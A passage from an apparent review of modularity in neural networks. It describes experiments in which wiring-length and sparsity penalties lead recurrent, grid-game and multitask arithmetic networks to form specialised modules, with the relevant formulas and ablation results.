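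Specialisation also changed over the several time steps in which these recurrent networks processed a single input. When the halves had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If the images contained changing noise, it kept falling as the halves exchanged more information. In another test, where the digits appeared at different times, a half began to specialise in the other half's digit before its own appeared. A single score at the last step would not have shown these changes, just as an average over a face cell's whole response can hide its change of code.

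### Modules for directions of movement

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalized long connections instead of fixing a boundary between two sub-networks. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train small networks to move an agent around a grid. The agent had to avoid obstacles that moved or find the correct key. Its network received the relative coordinates of objects and chose a direction.

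The experimenters gave each unit a position and added a penalty based on the distance $d_{ij}$ between connected units:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\lvert w_{ij}\rvert+1\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $d_s$ adjusts how much distance matters relative to the size of a weight. The logarithm pushes the network toward a few large weights instead of many small ones. If $d_{ij}-d_s=1$, the penalty is about 0.69 for one weight of 1 and about 0.81 for two weights of 0.5. A penalty on absolute weights would be 1 in both cases.

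During training, the experimenters also swapped the positions of strongly connected units when this reduced the penalty. The swaps moved units that work together closer to each other, much as the advantage of short wiring does in the brain.

The networks formed a separate module for movement along each axis. Horizontal coordinates fed the units that chose left or right, and vertical coordinates fed the units that chose up or down. The second and third layers of weights separated first, while the first layer still shared features. With a strong enough penalty, the modules became completely independent in the obstacle games. In the key game, both modules still used the identity of the correct key, because the agent needed it to choose moves along either axis.

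Soligo and colleagues tested what each module did by replacing all of its parameters with a large negative value. In one three-dimensional game, this reduced forward and backward movements by 83%. In a key-game network, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down movements by 95%. A network with a weaker penalty showed less separation: disabling its vertical module reduced vertical movements by 91%, but disabling its horizontal module reduced horizontal movements by only 42%.

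Each module serves two possible outputs, such as left and right, rather than a single action. It tracks an object's position along one axis, which is a property of the input, so it fits the pattern-based definition better. But moving along an axis could also count as a small task. Because the rules of the game link coordinates to actions, the experiment cannot show which of the two the modules formed around.

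The separation reduced performance in some games. When modules first appeared, the success rate was 11.4% lower in the two-dimensional obstacle game and 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional version, but only 0.8% lower in the key game. The resulting networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis, and found only one module.

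### Separate and shared parts in the same network

Networks can also form specialised parts when training penalises weights without assigning units to positions or groups. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* studies networks that learn five calculations at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The main networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. The calculations shared the same inputs, but each had its own outputs.

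The experimenters removed each weight $q$ in turn and measured its importance for rule $r$:

$$S_{r,q}=\mathbb E_x\big\lVert f_r(x)-f_r^{(-q)}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the network's output for the rule, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output without the weight. For each rule, they kept the highest-scoring weights, up to a quarter of each matrix, and set the others to zero. These are the subnetworks described earlier, each of which worked better on its own rule than on the others.

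The accuracy of the subnetworks is stronger evidence than the number of weights that belong to only one rule. If the method picked a quarter of the weights for each of five rules at random, about 40% of all weights would still belong to exactly one rule, and another 37% would belong to several. But there would be no reason to expect random sets of weights to preserve one calculation in particular.

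Penalising the absolute values of the weights produced smaller and more specialised subnetworks than penalising their squares. The experimenters also scored each selected weight by how strongly its importance was concentrated on a single rule, with higher scores meaning more specialisation. Without a penalty, the median scores in the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 at the end of training. With a strong penalty, the deepest layer's score rose from 0.52 to 0.88 during the recorded part of training, while the first layer remained much less specialised.

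Early layers therefore still served several calculations, while later layers became more specific to one. The early layers of EMO, the competing image modules and the grid-game networks also divided less readily. This may be because early patterns are reusable, because early layers are farther from the output, or both. In the calculation networks, the experimenters gave each rule its own outputs, so the deepest hidden layer was also the closest to a division they had built in.

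Giving one rule more weight during training affected what the network shared between rules as well as what it kept separate. The experimenters gave one rule at a time five times its usual weight. Emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved accuracy on every rule, while emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved accuracy on that rule but reduced average accuracy on the others.

The experimenters also connected subnetworks in new ways without further training. They passed the result of the addition subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork to calculate $a(a+b)$. They also calculated $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and added the results. With strong penalties, both combinations were at least as accurate as the original network on this rule, so the parts were reusable, as expected if modules are operations. But the experimenters made the connections and converted the intermediate results to binary inputs themselves,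 and the original network had learned $a(a+b)$ directly, so the experiment does not show that the network would have reused addition and multiplication on its own.
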